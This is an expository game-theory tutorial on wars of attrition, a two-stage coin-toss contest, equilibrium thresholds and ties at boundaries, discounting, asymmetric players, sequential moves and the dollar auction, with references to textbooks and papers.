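*Multi-agent Economics and the Emergence of Critical Markets* (2018) notes that as a parameter varies, players' rankings of their options change, which may change the Nash equilibria. In this game, a ranking changes at c = 6, but the Nash equilibria stay the same.

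Counting equilibria doesn't reveal this threshold either, because there are two subgame-perfect equilibria on each side of it. The same thing happens in a map of two-player, two-action games in *Singularities and Catastrophes in Economics* (2019). Each player either cooperates or defects. They get 1 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect, and the other two payoffs vary. In one region of the map, the two pure equilibria are both players cooperating and both players defecting. A neighbouring region also has two, but in each of them one player cooperates and the other defects.

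Stage 2 of the coin-toss game crosses a different line on that map, the one where cooperating with a defector (here, quitting against a fighter) becomes better than defecting too. Quitting against a fighter always brings 0, while fighting back brings 6 − c, which is negative once c exceeds 6. Below that threshold the only equilibrium is for both players to fight. Above it there are two equilibria, and in each only one player fights.

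### At the boundaries

At c = 3, FF earns 6 − 6 = 0 against FF, the same as quitting, so FF, QF and QQ are all best responses to it. The game therefore has five equilibria, (FF, FF) from just below the threshold and the four from just above it. Stage 2 has no tie, because fighting a fighter there earns $3. Both players would therefore fight in stage 2, so only the three equilibria in which both strategies have F as their second letter are subgame-perfect.

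At c = 6 the tie is in stage 2, where a player facing a fighter gets 0 either way. Stage 2 then has three pure equilibria, (F, F), (F, Q) and (Q, F), and we solve stage 1 for each. If both would fight in stage 2, both continuation payoffs are 0 and a stage 1 fight costs each player $6, so one fights and the other quits in stage 1, giving (FF, QF) and (QF, FF). If player 1 would win stage 2, the only equilibrium is (FF, QQ), and if player 2 would win it, the only one is (QQ, FF). All four Nash equilibria are therefore subgame-perfect at this one cost.

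At c = 12, FF earns 12 − 12 = 0 against FQ, the same as quitting at once. All eight Nash equilibria and all four subgame-perfect equilibria from the top interval already exist at this value.

Another way to get these results is to take one pair at a time and ask for which costs it is an equilibrium.

| Pair | Nash equilibrium when | Subgame-perfect when |
|---|---|---|
| (FF, FF) | c ≤ 3 | c ≤ 3 |
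| (FF, QF) | c ≥ 3 | 3 ≤ c ≤ 6 |
| (FF, QQ) | c ≥ 3 | c ≥ 6 |
| (FQ, QF) | c ≥ 12 | c ≥ 12 |
| (FQ, QQ) | c ≥ 12 | never |

Every range includes its end point, because an equilibrium requires only that no other plan does *better*. Neighbouring ranges therefore overlap at their boundary, where the equilibria from both sides hold. A weak inequality (≤ or ≥) gives the condition for a pair to be an equilibrium, and a strict one (< or >) gives the condition for it to be the *only* one. For example, "both fight if c < 3, and one quits if c ≥ 3" leaves out the equilibrium at c = 3 in which both fight.

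Feinstein (2020), in *Continuity and sensitivity analysis of parameterized Nash games*, proves that end points are included for a broad class of games with continuous payoffs, and describes this result as well known. If equilibria approach some pair of strategies as the parameter approaches some value, that pair is an equilibrium at that value. So equilibria can't vanish at the boundary, but extra ones can appear there.

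Feinstein's example has two players who each choose a number between 0 and 1. Player 2 does best to match player 1, and player 1 does best to choose x times player 2's number, capped at 1. When x is below 1, the only equilibrium is for both to choose 0. When x is above 1, the equilibria are for both to choose 0 or for both to choose 1. When x is exactly 1, any matching pair is an equilibrium. For example, both can choose 0.4, even though that is not the limit of equilibria as x approaches 1 from either side.

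Extra equilibria can also appear in games where each player has only two actions. Osborne (2023), in *Solution manual for An Introduction to Game Theory*, solves a prisoner's dilemma in which each suspect also cares about the other's payoff, with a weight of α. The only equilibrium is for both to inform if α is below 1/2, and for both to keep quiet if α is above 1/2. At exactly 1/2, all four outcomes are equilibria. The two in which only one suspect informs are equilibria at no other value, because the quiet suspect is willing to keep quiet only if α is at least 1/2, and the informer is willing to inform only if α is at most 1/2.

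So although the boundary sets in the coin-toss game are just the sets from the two sides put together, we can't assume this of another game. Step 5 of the procedure is there for that reason. (Allowing mixed strategies adds more at c = 3 here too. If player 1 plays FF, player 2 can mix FF and QQ in any proportion.)

The boundary cases matter because exercises tend to use round numbers, such as a cost of $3 and a prize of $12, which put the cost at exactly a quarter of the prize. A cost measured to enough decimal places would almost never fall exactly on that boundary.

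### What an observer would see

When c is below $3, both players fight in both stages and a coin toss decides who gets the $12. When c is above $3, one player fights and the other quits at once. Raising the cost of fighting past $3 therefore makes the players better off as a group. At c = $2.90 they spend a total of $11.60 and are left with 20 cents each on average. At c = $3.10 nobody pays anything, and one of them gets the whole $12.

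On both sides of c = 6 and of c = 12, one player fights, the other quits, and the payoffs are 12 and 0. Crossing 6 changes which plans are credible. Below 6, the quitter would fight if the game reached stage 2, so a plan to quit there is not credible. Above 6, a plan to fight in stage 2 is not credible if the other player is going to fight there too.

As in the basic game, the difference would appear if player 2 fought by mistake in stage 1 and both players then followed their subgame-perfect plans.

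- At c = $5.90, both fight again and the coin decides. Each ends with 6 − 11.80, an average loss of $5.80.
- At c = $6.10, player 2 quits in stage 2. Player 1 ends with a gain of $5.90 and player 2 with a loss of $6.10.

Raising the cost of a fight by 20 cents increases player 1's payoff by $11.70 and reduces player 2's by 30 cents. Records of ordinary play, in which nobody makes a mistake, would not help an economist tell whether c was 5 or 8, but asking players to write out their full plans in advance might.

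### Exercises about every equilibrium

In many exercises, the task is only to find the parameter values for which every subgame-perfect equilibrium has some property, not to map all the equilibria. Polak's "Dating" problem, which *Game Theory Assignment 2 Solution* also reuses, is a good one to compare with the coin-toss game. In the assignment's version, Alice can stay at home with a book, which is worth 3/4 to her, or go out with Bob. If she goes out, they choose simultaneously between the opera and a movie, and both get nothing if they choose differently. The opera together is worth k to Alice and 1 to Bob, and the movie together is worth 1 to Alice and 2 to Bob. For which k does Alice go out in every subgame-perfect equilibrium?

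We start with the evening out, as we would start with stage 2. It has three equilibria. In the first, both go to the opera and Alice gets k. In the second, both go to the movie and she gets 1. In the third, they randomise. Bob chooses the opera with probability 1/(k + 1), so Alice expects k/(k + 1) from either choice. Alice chooses the opera with probability 2/3, which makes Bob indifferent.

For Alice to go out whichever of the three equilibria she expects, the worst one must be worth at least as much to her as the book. The worst is the randomised one, which gives her k/(k + 1), less than both k and 1. This equals the book's 3/4 when k = 3. When k = 2 it is only 2/3, so she stays at home if she expects Bob to randomise. *Game Theory Assignment 2 Solution* gives the answer as k ≥ 3.

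This is nearly right, but the answer should be k > 3, because the question was about *every* equilibrium. At k = 3, Alice gets 3/4 whether she goes out or stays at home with the book, so staying at home is also a best response, and there is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which she does. The solution's k ≥ 3 is the condition for Alice to be willing to go out whatever the couple would do afterwards.

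The same distinction applies to the coin-toss game. Some pure subgame-perfect equilibrium involves a fight when c ≤ 3, and every one does when c < 3. None does when c > 3. In each case "some" goes with the weak inequality and "every" with the strict one, because an extra equilibrium at the boundary can make a claim about some equilibrium true and a claim about every equilibrium false.

*Problem Ödevi 9* (Polak, 2007), a Turkish translation of the original problem set, calls the players Cheryl and Derrick instead of Alice and Bob and assumes that k > 1. Both pure equilibria of the evening out then give Cheryl at least 1, so someone who looked only at pure strategies would conclude that she always goes out. The assignment instead allows any k above 0 and includes a hint not to forget the mixed equilibrium.

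Another problem in the set has a tie that matters more. Arnold and Boris have each put D dollars in a bank. If both leave their money in for two periods, each gets R. If both withdraw in the first period, the bank fails and each gets r. If only one withdraws in the first period, he gets 2r − D and the other gets D. The payoffs satisfy R > r > D. In the second period withdrawing is always better, so both do, and only the first-period choices remain to be solved. A run, in which both withdraw in the first period, is always an equilibrium, since a player who stayed in would get D instead of r. Both staying in is also an equilibrium if R + D ≥ 2r. Polak asks for the cases R + D > 2r and R + D < 2r but leaves out the tie, R + D = 2r, where both equilibria exist.

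Polak then supposes that R + D > 2r and that the bank's manager guarantees everyone at least r if the bank fails in the first period. A run is still an equilibrium, but only because of a tie. If Boris withdraws, Arnold now gets r whether he withdraws or not, so withdrawing is still a best response. If Boris stays in, Arnold does strictly better by staying in too. So Arnold is now willing to withdraw only if he is certain that Boris will.

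## Modelling choices that move the thresholds

The coin-toss game differs from the basic game only in what happens to the prize after two fights, yet it has three thresholds instead of one. Changing which players lose payoff from a fight, how much a later prize counts, or whether the two players are alike also moves the thresholds and can change the number of equilibria.

### Who pays when the rival quits

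In the basic game, a fighter loses c only if the rival also fights. This suits contests such as a price war, in which two firms lose money only while both are still in the market. In other contests, a fighter loses c even if the rival quits. A plaintiff, for example, has to pay a lawyer to prepare for a hearing before knowing whether the defendant will give in. *The War of Attrition*, a set of class slides, has a game of this kind, in which a $20 bill goes to the last person left and in every round each participant either donates $2 to the school or leaves. The winner pays $2 even in the round in which the last rival drops out.

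Suppose, then, that a fighter pays c in every stage, whatever the rival does. Stage 2 becomes:

| Stage 2 | Fight | Quit |
|---|---|---|
| **Fight** | −c, −c | v − c, 0 |
| **Quit** | 0, v − c | 0, 0 |

When c is below v, this stage has the same pure equilibria as before, with one player fighting and the other quitting, but the winner now collects v − c. If both players expect player 1 to win stage 2, a fight in stage 1 is worth −c + (v − c) = v − 2c to player 1, who incurs c in stage 1, when the rival fights, and again in stage 2, when the rival quits.

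Suppose v = $10 and player 1 would win stage 2. At c = $4, player 1 gets $2 from fighting a fighter in stage 1 and $6 from fighting a quitter, so player 1 fights and player 2 quits. Swapping the players gives the other subgame-perfect equilibrium, so the two are (FF, QQ) and (QQ, FF). At c = $6, player 1 gets −$2 from fighting a fighter and $4 from fighting a quitter, so player 1 fights only if player 2 quits. Either player can then be the one to quit in stage 1, which adds (QF, FQ) and (FQ, QF), for four equilibria in all.

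At c = $12, a player who fights pays $12 for a $10 prize even if the rival quits. Quitting is better than fighting in both stages whatever the rival does, so (QQ, QQ) is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, and nobody gets the prize. The other three Nash equilibria, (QF, QF), (QF, QQ) and (QQ, QF), are not subgame-perfect because at least one player plans to fight in stage 2, which would be a certain loss.

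| Cost c, with v = 10 | Subgame-perfect, fighter pays only if the rival fights | Subgame-perfect, fighter always pays |
|---|---|---|
| below 5 | (FF, QQ) each way (2) | (FF, QQ) each way (2) |
| 5 to just under 10 | (FF, QQ) each way (2) | (FF, QQ) and (FQ, QF) each way (4) |
| exactly 10 | (FF, QQ) and (FQ, QF) each way (4) | every pair in which the players never both fight in the same stage (9) |
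| above 10 | (FF, QQ) and (FQ, QF) each way (4) | (QQ, QQ) (1) |

The game has nine equilibria at c = 10 because the payoff from winning is then exactly zero, the same as from quitting. Each stage therefore has three pure equilibria, including the one in which both players quit, and any equilibrium in one stage can be combined with any in the other.

In *Game Theory Assignment 2 Solution*, c is greater than v and the game has nine equilibria. If a fighter had to pay c even when the opponent quit, (QQ, QQ) would replace all nine, because winning v would mean paying at least c.

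A reader who gets a threshold of v/2 for the basic game may have solved the variant with a different cost rule by mistake, so rereading the cost rule can help.

Blevins (2006), in *Problem Session 6*, includes an exam question that explicitly requires the winner to pay the fighting cost c in the period when the rival quits. The prize v is worth between c and 2c. The war has no fixed last period, but player 1 has the resources for only T fights, while player 2 has no limit. The range for the prize is essential because if both players fight at date T, player 1 has to quit at the next date, and player 2's payoff from date T onward is v − 2c, which is negative when v is less than 2c.

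Because v is below 2c, player 2 would rather quit at date T than fight if player 1 fights, so player 1's limited resources do not determine who wins. If v were above 2c, player 2 would certainly fight at date T. Player 1 would foresee this and quit at T and, by the same reasoning, at every earlier date, so player 2 would win at once.

The rule for what happens when both players quit together can also matter. In the class slides' formal model, they split the prize. Adding this rule to the basic game changes none of its pure subgame-perfect equilibria, because fighting a quitter wins the whole prize for free instead of half. If fighters pay even when the opponent quits, the rule removes the range with four equilibria. At v = $10 and c = $6, fighting a quitter brings $4 and quitting alongside one brings $5, so both players quit at once and take $5 each. *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time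 with Complete Information* warns that versions with separate stages are particularly sensitive to the treatment of ties. When players can quit at any instant, ties have probability zero.

A cost can also depend on what a player plans, even if the fight never happens. Take the basic game with v = $10 and c = $4, and suppose that anyone whose plan includes fighting in stage 2 must pay a lawyer a nonrefundable 10 cents at the start. Against a rival who quits at once, FQ is now the best plan because it avoids the lawyer's fee. Against FQ, the best plan is FF, which earns $5.90. Against FF, the best plan is to quit at once. These best responses form a cycle, so the game no longer has a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium.

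Betto and Thomas (2021), in *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers*, prove a related result for contests in which two players choose effort from a continuous range. An unavoidable cost that depends on a player's own choice is enough to ensure exactly one equilibrium, in which the players randomise. The classic war of attrition has no such cost, because the winner's cost depends on when the loser quits. A player whose rival quits at once can therefore plan to hold out for ever at no cost.

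### A prize that comes later

Leaving out discounting is reasonable if the two stages are a minute apart, as in a classroom, but less so if they are court hearings a year apart. The usual correction is a discount factor δ, here the value today of a dollar received one stage later. *Supplemental Notes on Wars of Attrition* (Morgan, 2005) applies it to two firms fighting to become a monopoly. Winning after t periods is worth δᵗv, and the paper discounts the costs of later periods in the same way.

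With a discount factor δ, stage 2 of the basic game does not change, because all its payoffs arrive at the same time. In stage 1, a player who fights and expects to win in stage 2 gets −c + δv, so the threshold moves from c = v to c = δv.

With v = $10 and δ = 0.8, the threshold for c is $8. At c = $9 without discounting, the player who expects to win stage 2 gains $1 by fighting through stage 1, and there are two subgame-perfect equilibria. With δ = 0.8, that player loses $1 by fighting, because the $10 is worth only $8 today. Quitting against a fighter is then better, so (QF, FQ) and (FQ, QF) also become subgame-perfect equilibria. Costs between $8 and $10 give four equilibria instead of two.

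A factor of 0.8 is low for interest alone, since it corresponds to a rate of 25% between stages. But δ can also stand for risk. If the prize has a one in five chance of vanishing before stage 2, say because a court strikes down the patent two firms are fighting over, the calculation is the same as with a δ of 0.8.

What moves the threshold is the delay between paying for a fight and collecting the prize. If the bill for stage 1 arrives only when stage 2 begins, the player who expects to win gets δ(v − c), which is positive whenever c is below v, and the threshold is back at v. For the same reason, discounting leaves alone any threshold that comes from a comparison within one stage:

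- In the coin-toss game with v = $12 and δ = 0.8, the thresholds at $3 and $12 fall to $2.67 and $9.60. The threshold at $6 stays, because it compares fighting and quitting within stage 2.
- When fighters always pay and v is $10, the lower threshold falls from $5 to $4.44, or δv/(1 + δ). The upper one stays at $10, because a player who fights a quitter pays and wins in the same stage.

Discounting also makes the payoff from quitting matter. Levin (2004), in *Wars of Attrition*, counts two costs of delay: the cash spent while the fight goes on, and the interest lost on whatever the player could have had by conceding. In the basic game the quitter gets zero, so no interest is lost.

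Suppose instead that each player receives $5 when the game ends, on top of any winnings. Without discounting, this adds $5 to every payoff and leaves the thresholds unchanged. With δ = 0.8 and v = $10, quitting brings $5, while fighting and then winning brings 0.8 × 15 − c, or 12 − c. Fighting is better only if c is below $7, compared with $8 without the payment.

### When the players are not alike

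So far both players have had the same prize and cost, which keeps the algebra short and may be a fair assumption for two students in a classroom. In *Continuing Wars of Attrition*, Agastya and McAfee (2006) observe that unequal contests appear to be more common, and ask why the weaker player doesn't concede immediately. In the basic game, subgame perfection doesn't require the weaker player to concede at all.

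Let player 1 have prize v₁ and cost c₁, and player 2 have v₂ and c₂. Stage 2 still has two pure equilibria, one won by each player. If both expect player 1 to win stage 2, (FF, QQ) is subgame-perfect at any cost. (QF, FQ) is also subgame-perfect if c₁ is at least v₁, because fighting on to win stage 2 would then give player 1 no more than quitting at once. The same holds with the players' roles swapped. There are therefore two pure subgame-perfect equilibria, plus one for each player whose cost is at least their prize.

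For example, let both prizes be $10, with c₁ = $4 and c₂ = $12. The three equilibria are (FF, QQ), (QQ, FF) and (FQ, QF). Player 1 wins in two of them, but the equilibrium in which player 2 wins exists however unequal the costs are. If a fight cost player 1 one cent and player 2 a thousand dollars, (QQ, FF) would still be subgame-perfect. Player 2's threat to fight is credible because player 1 plans to quit, and fighting costs nothing when the opponent quits. Levin finds the same in continuous time, where in equilibrium either player may quit at once while the other never does.

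In this example, the stronger player, player 1, wins the prize if fighters pay even when their opponent quits. Player 2 would then have to spend $12 to win $10, so player 2 quits in both stages. Player 1 fights, and (FF, QQ) is the only equilibrium left.

Players can also differ in patience. With separate discount factors, player 1's threshold is δ₁v₁ and player 2's is δ₂v₂. If both prizes are $10, both costs are $9, and the discount factors are 0.95 and 0.8, only player 2's cost is above that player's threshold, so there are three equilibria. Player 1, who is more patient, wins two of them. *Reputation and Patience in the “War of Attrition”* (Kornhauser, Rubinstein and Wilson, 1986) also treats the more impatient player as the weaker one, and shows that this player concedes immediately when a small element of irrational behaviour is added to the game.

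### How the stronger player's threat can settle the coin-toss game

In the coin-toss game, unequal costs alone can leave a single subgame-perfect equilibrium without changing the pure Nash equilibria. Let v be $12, c₁ be $4 and c₂ be $8. Each player's best reply to FF is to quit at once, and the best reply to FQ is FF, which earns $8 for player 1 and $4 for player 2. The pure Nash equilibria are therefore (FF, QF), (FF, QQ), (QF, FF) and (QQ, FF), the same four as when both costs are $4 or both are $8.

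Stage 2 looks like this:

| Stage 2, c₁ = 4, c₂ = 8 | Fight | Quit |
|---|---|---|
| **Fight** | 2, −2 | 12, 0 |
| **Quit** | 0, 12 | 0, 0 |

Player 1 does better by fighting whatever player 2 does, since even a coin toss is worth $6 and costs only $4. Player 2, who would pay $8 for the same coin toss, quits. Stage 2 has no other equilibrium, and this rules out both pairs in which player 1 gives way:

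- In (QQ, FF), player 1 plans to quit in stage 2, although fighting there would bring $2.
- In (QF, FF), player 2 plans to fight in stage 2 against a player who is certain to fight back, and would lose $2.

If player 1 quits at the start, no choice of second letters gives a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Player 1 knows that player 2 will quit in stage 2, so fighting once costs $4 and wins $12. Player 1 therefore fights in stage 1, and player 2 quits. (FF, QF) is not subgame perfect either, because player 2 would not fight in stage 2, so only (FF, QQ) is left.

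A tiny difference in costs can determine the winner. If both players have a cost of $5.99, or both have a cost of $6.01, either can win. If player 1's cost is $5.99 and player 2's is $6.01, player 1 wins in the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. But a bigger difference doesn't always determine the winner. The table gives the equilibria for v = $12 when player 1's cost is lower and neither cost is exactly at a threshold.

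| Player 1's cost | Player 2's cost | Subgame-perfect equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| below 3 | below 3 | (FF, FF) |
| below 3 | 3 to 6 | (FF, QF) |
| 3 to 6 | 3 to 6 | (FF, QF), (QF, FF) |
| below 6 | above 6 | (FF, QQ) |
| 6 to 12 | 6 to 12 | (FF, QQ), (QQ, FF) |
| 6 to 12 | above 12 | (FF, QQ), (QQ, FF), (FQ, QF) |
| above 12 | above 12 | (FF, QQ), (QQ, FF), (QF, FQ), (FQ, QF) |

With costs of $3.50 and $5, both players would fight in stage 2, but neither wants to pay to get there, so either may quit first. The player with the lower cost is sure to win only if the $3 or $6 threshold lies between the two costs.

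Hasker's *Practice Questions* sets a longer game of this kind, in which two players with unequal costs split the prize if both fight to the end. It asks students to find the cost below which a player fights at each stage whatever the rival does, assuming that both would fight from then on. For a $12 prize, this threshold is $6 in the last stage, $3 with two stages left and $2 with three left. Hasker then asks students to discuss how the equilibria have the flavour of "the strong will win the prize." Adding a third stage separates players with costs of $1.90 and $2.90, who would both fight to the end in the two-stage game. It does not separate players with costs of $3.50 and $5, because no threshold falls between them.

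Bilodeau and Slivinski (1994), in *Toilet Cleaning and Department Chairing*, apply the same backward reasoning to a group waiting for somebody to volunteer for a job that nobody wants. If the group has a limited time to enjoy the benefit, the job eventually stops being worth doing for each member. The last person for whom it is still worth doing cannot credibly refuse at that stage, so, working backwards, that person volunteers immediately. Other things being equal, this is the person who gains the most from the job relative to its cost, so having more at stake is a disadvantage here. With unlimited time, any member could be the volunteer.

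Bilodeau and Slivinski call their outcome only "almost always" unique because two people might be exactly tied. The coin-toss game has the same exception. If player 1's cost is exactly $6 and player 2's is $8, player 1 does equally well by quitting or fighting when player 2 fights in stage 2, so the equilibrium in which player 2 wins comes back.

*Volunteering a Public Service* tested whether people with unequal stakes would play the unique subgame-perfect equilibrium of a volunteering game. The data contradicted the idea that players saw it as the obvious way to play. Their behaviour was better explained by their trying to maximise their expected payoff without being able to predict their opponents accurately. This is also a problem for the coin-toss result, because player 1 wins at once only if player 2 works out that player 1 would fight in stage 2, and a cost difference of two cents gives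 player 2 very little reason to be sure.

### What a written problem must specify

A problem can be solved as written only if it gives:

- the number of stages, and whether the players choose at the same time
- who pays c, and in particular whether a fighter pays when the rival quits
- what each player gets if both quit in the same stage
- what happens to the prize if both fight in the last stage
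- when the players pay their costs and collect the prize, and the discount factor if there is one
- each player's prize and cost, and whether the other player knows them
- the range of the parameter, including whether it can equal a threshold

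## Games in which the two sides take turns

When both players choose at the same moment, a player can plan to fight in the belief that the rival is quitting. This no longer works if player 2 sees player 1's move before choosing. We can see how much this changes by keeping the coin-toss game and its $12 prize and having player 1 move first.

In each of two rounds, player 1 moves first and either fights or quits. If player 1 quits, player 2 takes the $12 and the game ends. If player 1 fights, player 2 either fights back or quits. The cost of a fight and the coin toss after a second fight are the same as before. Each player still has the four plans FF, FQ, QF and QQ, but each of player 2's letters now stands for its response if player 1 fights in that round.

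A game like this has perfect information, because players move one at a time and know every earlier move. Each decision therefore starts a subgame, and backward induction requires comparing only two payoffs at a time. Osborne states that every finite game with perfect information has at least one subgame-perfect equilibrium in pure strategies, whereas games with simultaneous moves may not have one.

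### Solving the coin-toss game node by node

There are four decisions, and we take the last one first.

1. **Round 2, player 2, after player 1 has fought.** Fighting back brings 6 − c and quitting brings 0, so player 2 fights if c is below $6 and quits if it is above.
2. **Round 2, player 1.** If c is below $6, player 2 will fight back, which leaves player 1 with 6 − c, still more than 0. If c is above $6, player 2 will quit and player 1 gets $12. Player 1 fights in both cases.
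3. **Round 1, player 2, after player 1 has fought.** If c is below $6, fighting now leads to a second fight and a total of 6 − 2c, which is positive only when c is below $3. If c is above $6, player 2 would pay c now and then quit, for a total of −c. So player 2 fights below $3 and quits above it.
4. **Round 1, player 1.** Below $3, fighting brings 6 − 2c, which is more than 0. Above $3, player 2 quits and player 1 gets $12. Player 1 fights in both cases.

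| Cost c, with v = 12 | Subgame-perfect, taking turns | Subgame-perfect, choosing together |
|---|---|---|
| below 3 | (FF, FF) | (FF, FF) |
| 3 to 6 | (FF, QF) | (FF, QF), (QF, FF) |
| 6 to 12 | (FF, QQ) | (FF, QQ), (QQ, FF) |
| above 12 | (FF, QQ) | (FF, QQ), (QQ, FF), (QF, FQ), (FQ, QF) |

When c is below v/4, both players fight to the end. When c is above v/4, player 1 fights and player 2 quits at once. The threshold at v/2 affects only what player 2 would do in round 2, and c = v is no longer a threshold. When the players choose together and c is $15, (QF, FQ) is an equilibrium because fighting in round 1 costs player 2 nothing if player 1 quits. When they take turns, player 2 fights only after player 1 has fought, so fighting costs player 2 $15, and player 2 would then lose round 2 anyway.

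When the players take turns, the basic game, in which nobody gets the prize after two fights, has no thresholds. Fighting back in the last round lowers player 2's payoff by c and wins nothing, so player 2 quits for every c > 0, and (FF, QQ) is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium.

In the coin-toss game, ties bring extra equilibria at the two thresholds:

- At c = $3, player 2 gets 0 in round 1 from fighting or quitting. If player 2 quits, the equilibrium is (FF, QF). If player 2 fights, player 1 also gets 0 either way, which gives (FF, FF) and (QF, FF).
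- At c = $6, the tie is in round 2. If player 2 would quit there, the equilibrium is (FF, QQ). If player 2 would fight, player 1 is indifferent too. Player 1 may fight, which leads to (FF, QF), or quit, which leads to (QQ, FF), because player 2 would then happily pay $6 in round 1 to collect $12 in round 2.

### The threat that no longer works

Suppose c is $4 and player 2 announces a plan to fight whatever happens. If player 1 believes this, the best response is to quit at the start, as it was when the players chose at the same time. Player 2 wins the $12, so (QF, FF) and (QQ, FF) are still Nash equilibria.

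(QF, FF) is even subgame-perfect when the players choose simultaneously, because player 2's first fight is a best response to player 1's quitting. When they take turns, player 2 has to carry out the threat to fight after player 1 has already fought. Fighting on then yields −$2 and quitting yields 0, so player 2 would quit, and player 1 can therefore fight.

The two versions have the same Nash equilibria at every cost, and only the test for credibility gives a different result. Taking turns changes the payoffs only when play reaches a round in which both players plan to quit, because player 2 then takes a prize that nobody would have had. No such pair of plans is an equilibrium in either version, because player 1 would do better to fight if the round is the first, and to quit at the start if it is the second. The change also gives player 2 no new reason to switch plans, since fighting in that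 round would have won the same prize.

Player 2 can make the threat credible by making it expensive to back down. Suppose that before the game, player 2 gives a friend $3 while player 1 watches, and the friend keeps the money if player 2 ever quits. Quitting in round 1 now brings player 2 −$3 and fighting on brings −$2, so player 2 would fight, and player 1 does best to quit at the start. Player 2 then gets the prize and the deposit back. Similarly, in one of Osborne's exercises, an army holding an island deters an attack by burning the bridge it would have used to retreat. Osborne traces the idea back at least to Sun-tzu, who advised generals to leave a surrounded enemy a way out.

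Osborne has readers prove that if each player makes one choice and player 2 always has a single best response, player 1 does at least as well by moving first as in player 1's favourite equilibrium of the simultaneous game. The first player can still lose. If a fight costs player 1 $8 and player 2 $4, player 2 would fight in round 2 and player 1 would not. Player 2 would therefore pay $4 in round 1 to win $12, so player 1 quits at the start. Except at exact ties, moving first affects who wins only at costs where the simultaneous game did not determine the winner.

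### A small auction in which both bidders pay

When the rival fights, a player in these games can only fight back or give up. *The Dollar Auction game* (Shubik, 1971) introduced the dollar auction, in which players also choose how much to spend at each turn. An auctioneer sells a dollar to the highest bidder, but the two highest bidders both pay what they bid.

Osborne sets a version small enough to solve by hand. Two people each value an object at $2 and have $3 to spend. They take turns, and every bid must be a whole number of dollars above the last one. A player who passes ends the auction, the other gets the object, and both pay their last bids. In the tree, player 1 starts with four branches (player 1's payoff comes first):

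- **Pass.** Player 2 gets the object for nothing: 0, 2.
- **Bid $3.** Player 2 has too little money to go higher: −1, 0.
- **Bid $2.** Player 2 can pass, for 0, 0, or bid $3, for −2, −1.
- **Bid $1.** Player 2 can pass, for 1, 0, or bid $3, for −1, −1. Player 2 can also bid $2, and then player 1 can pass, for −1, 0, or bid $3, for −1, −2.

After an opening bid of $2, player 2 passes, because passing yields 0 and bidding yields −1. The rest of the tree has three ties, and each adds an equilibrium.

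The first tie is at the last decision. After bids of $1 and $2, player 1 loses $1 by either passing or bidding $3. If player 1 would bid $3, player 2 would lose $2 by bidding $2, so player 2 passes after an opening bid of $1. Player 1 then opens with $1 and makes a profit of $1.

If player 1 would pass instead, player 2 faces the second tie, getting 0 after the opening $1 either by passing or by bidding $2. Should player 2 pass, player 1 again opens with $1. Should player 2 bid $2, opening with $1 would lose player 1 the dollar. Player 1 is then left with the third tie, between passing and opening with $2, which both bring 0. Osborne's solution therefore has four subgame-perfect equilibria and three outcomes:

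| Player 1 after $1, $2 | Player 2 after $1 | Player 1 at the start | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| bids $3 | passes | bids $1 | 1, 0 |
| passes | passes | bids $1 | 1, 0 |
| passes | bids $2 | passes | 0, 2 |
| passes | bids $2 | bids $2 | 0, 0 |

At a prize of $1.99, player 1 strictly prefers to pass after bids of $1 and $2, and player 2 would lose a cent by bidding $2, so the second row is the only equilibrium. At $2.01, player 1 strictly prefers to bid $3 after those bids, and only the first row remains. The last two rows are equilibria only when the prize is exactly $2, so solving the game at nearby values would not reveal them. However, the exercise asks about exactly this prize, and player 1 makes nothing in those two rows.

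### O'Neill's opening bid

O'Neill (1986), in *International Escalation and the Dollar Auction*, solved the game for larger budgets. He removed the ties by assuming that a player doesn't bid when bidding and not bidding lead to the same payoff. With equal budgets of b and a stake of s, both counted in units of the smallest allowed bid, the first bidder should open with

(b − 1) mod (s − 1) + 1,

as Waniek, Nieścieruk and colleagues, in *Spiteful Bidding in the Dollar Auction*, state the result. Here "mod" means the remainder after division. The other player should then pass.

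O'Neill's example has nickel bids, a stake of a dollar and budgets of $2.50, so b = 50 and s = 20. Dividing 49 by 19 leaves a remainder of 11, and adding 1 gives 12 nickels, which is the $0.60 opening that O'Neill reports. In Osborne's auction, b = 3 and s = 2, and the formula gives $1. Under O'Neill's assumption about ties, the second row of the table applies, and player 1 also opens with $1.

The formula comes from backward induction. Money already bid is a sunk cost, so a player will raise by at most 95 cents to win a dollar. A bid of $2.50 wins because nobody can top it. A player who has bid $1.55 can reach $2.50 with a 95-cent raise, so a rival with a lower bid can't profitably compete. By the same argument, a bid of 60 cents is safe because it is 95 cents below $1.55. Subtracting another 95 cents would give a negative bid, so 60 cents is the lowest bid that wins.

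Suppose player 2 answers 60 cents with 95 cents, the highest bid that could still bring a profit. Player 1 then bids $1.55, and player 2, who is $1.55 short of the limit, cannot profitably continue. If player 1 had opened with only 55 cents, player 2 could have taken the safe position by bidding 60 cents. Player 1 would then have had to raise by a dollar to reach $1.55, which would bring no profit.

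| Budget of each player | Winning opening bid | First bidder's profit |
|---|---|---|
| $2.50 | $0.60 | $0.40 |
| $2.85 | $0.95 | $0.05 |
| $2.90 | $0.05 | $0.95 |

The first bidder wins in every row, but the winning bid depends on the bidders' full budgets, including money that nobody spends. Raising both budgets from $2.85 to $2.90 cuts the winning bid from 95 cents to 5 cents. Two bidders who disagree by a nickel about how much money they have could therefore disagree completely about who is winning. This makes the formula hard to believe as a description of what people do, though the reasoning behind it is sound.

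### Why bidding might escalate

People who play the dollar auction often do much worse than this. Osborne quotes Shubik's remark that total payments of three to five dollars were not uncommon. Payments that high can't occur in a pure-strategy subgame-perfect equilibrium, and no equilibrium can leave both bidders sure to lose money, because each could refuse to bid. O'Neill concluded that the auction, unlike the prisoner's dilemma, is not a trap in itself but exploits some irrationality in the bidders.

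A bidder who expects the rival to give up may have good reason to continue, though. Osborne supposes that the bids stand at $2.00 and $2.01. The lower bidder loses $2.00 by stopping, but only $1.02 by bidding $2.02 if the other then quits. Each raise makes sense given that belief, but both bidders may hold it.

Other authors changed O'Neill's assumptions to see whether escalation could be rational. In *Escalation and Cooperation in Conflict Situations*, Leininger (1989) found new strategies in the discrete game, but these still implied that rational players should not bid against each other. In a more general model, he found equilibria in which the bidders do escalate, starting out firm, then becoming conciliatory and ending in a "draw" at the same level of commitment. According to Waniek and colleagues, these equilibria involve mixed strategies, which O'Neill had excluded. In *Rational Escalation*,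 Demange (1992) proved that when the players are unsure of each other's strength, the only stable equilibrium may involve escalation.

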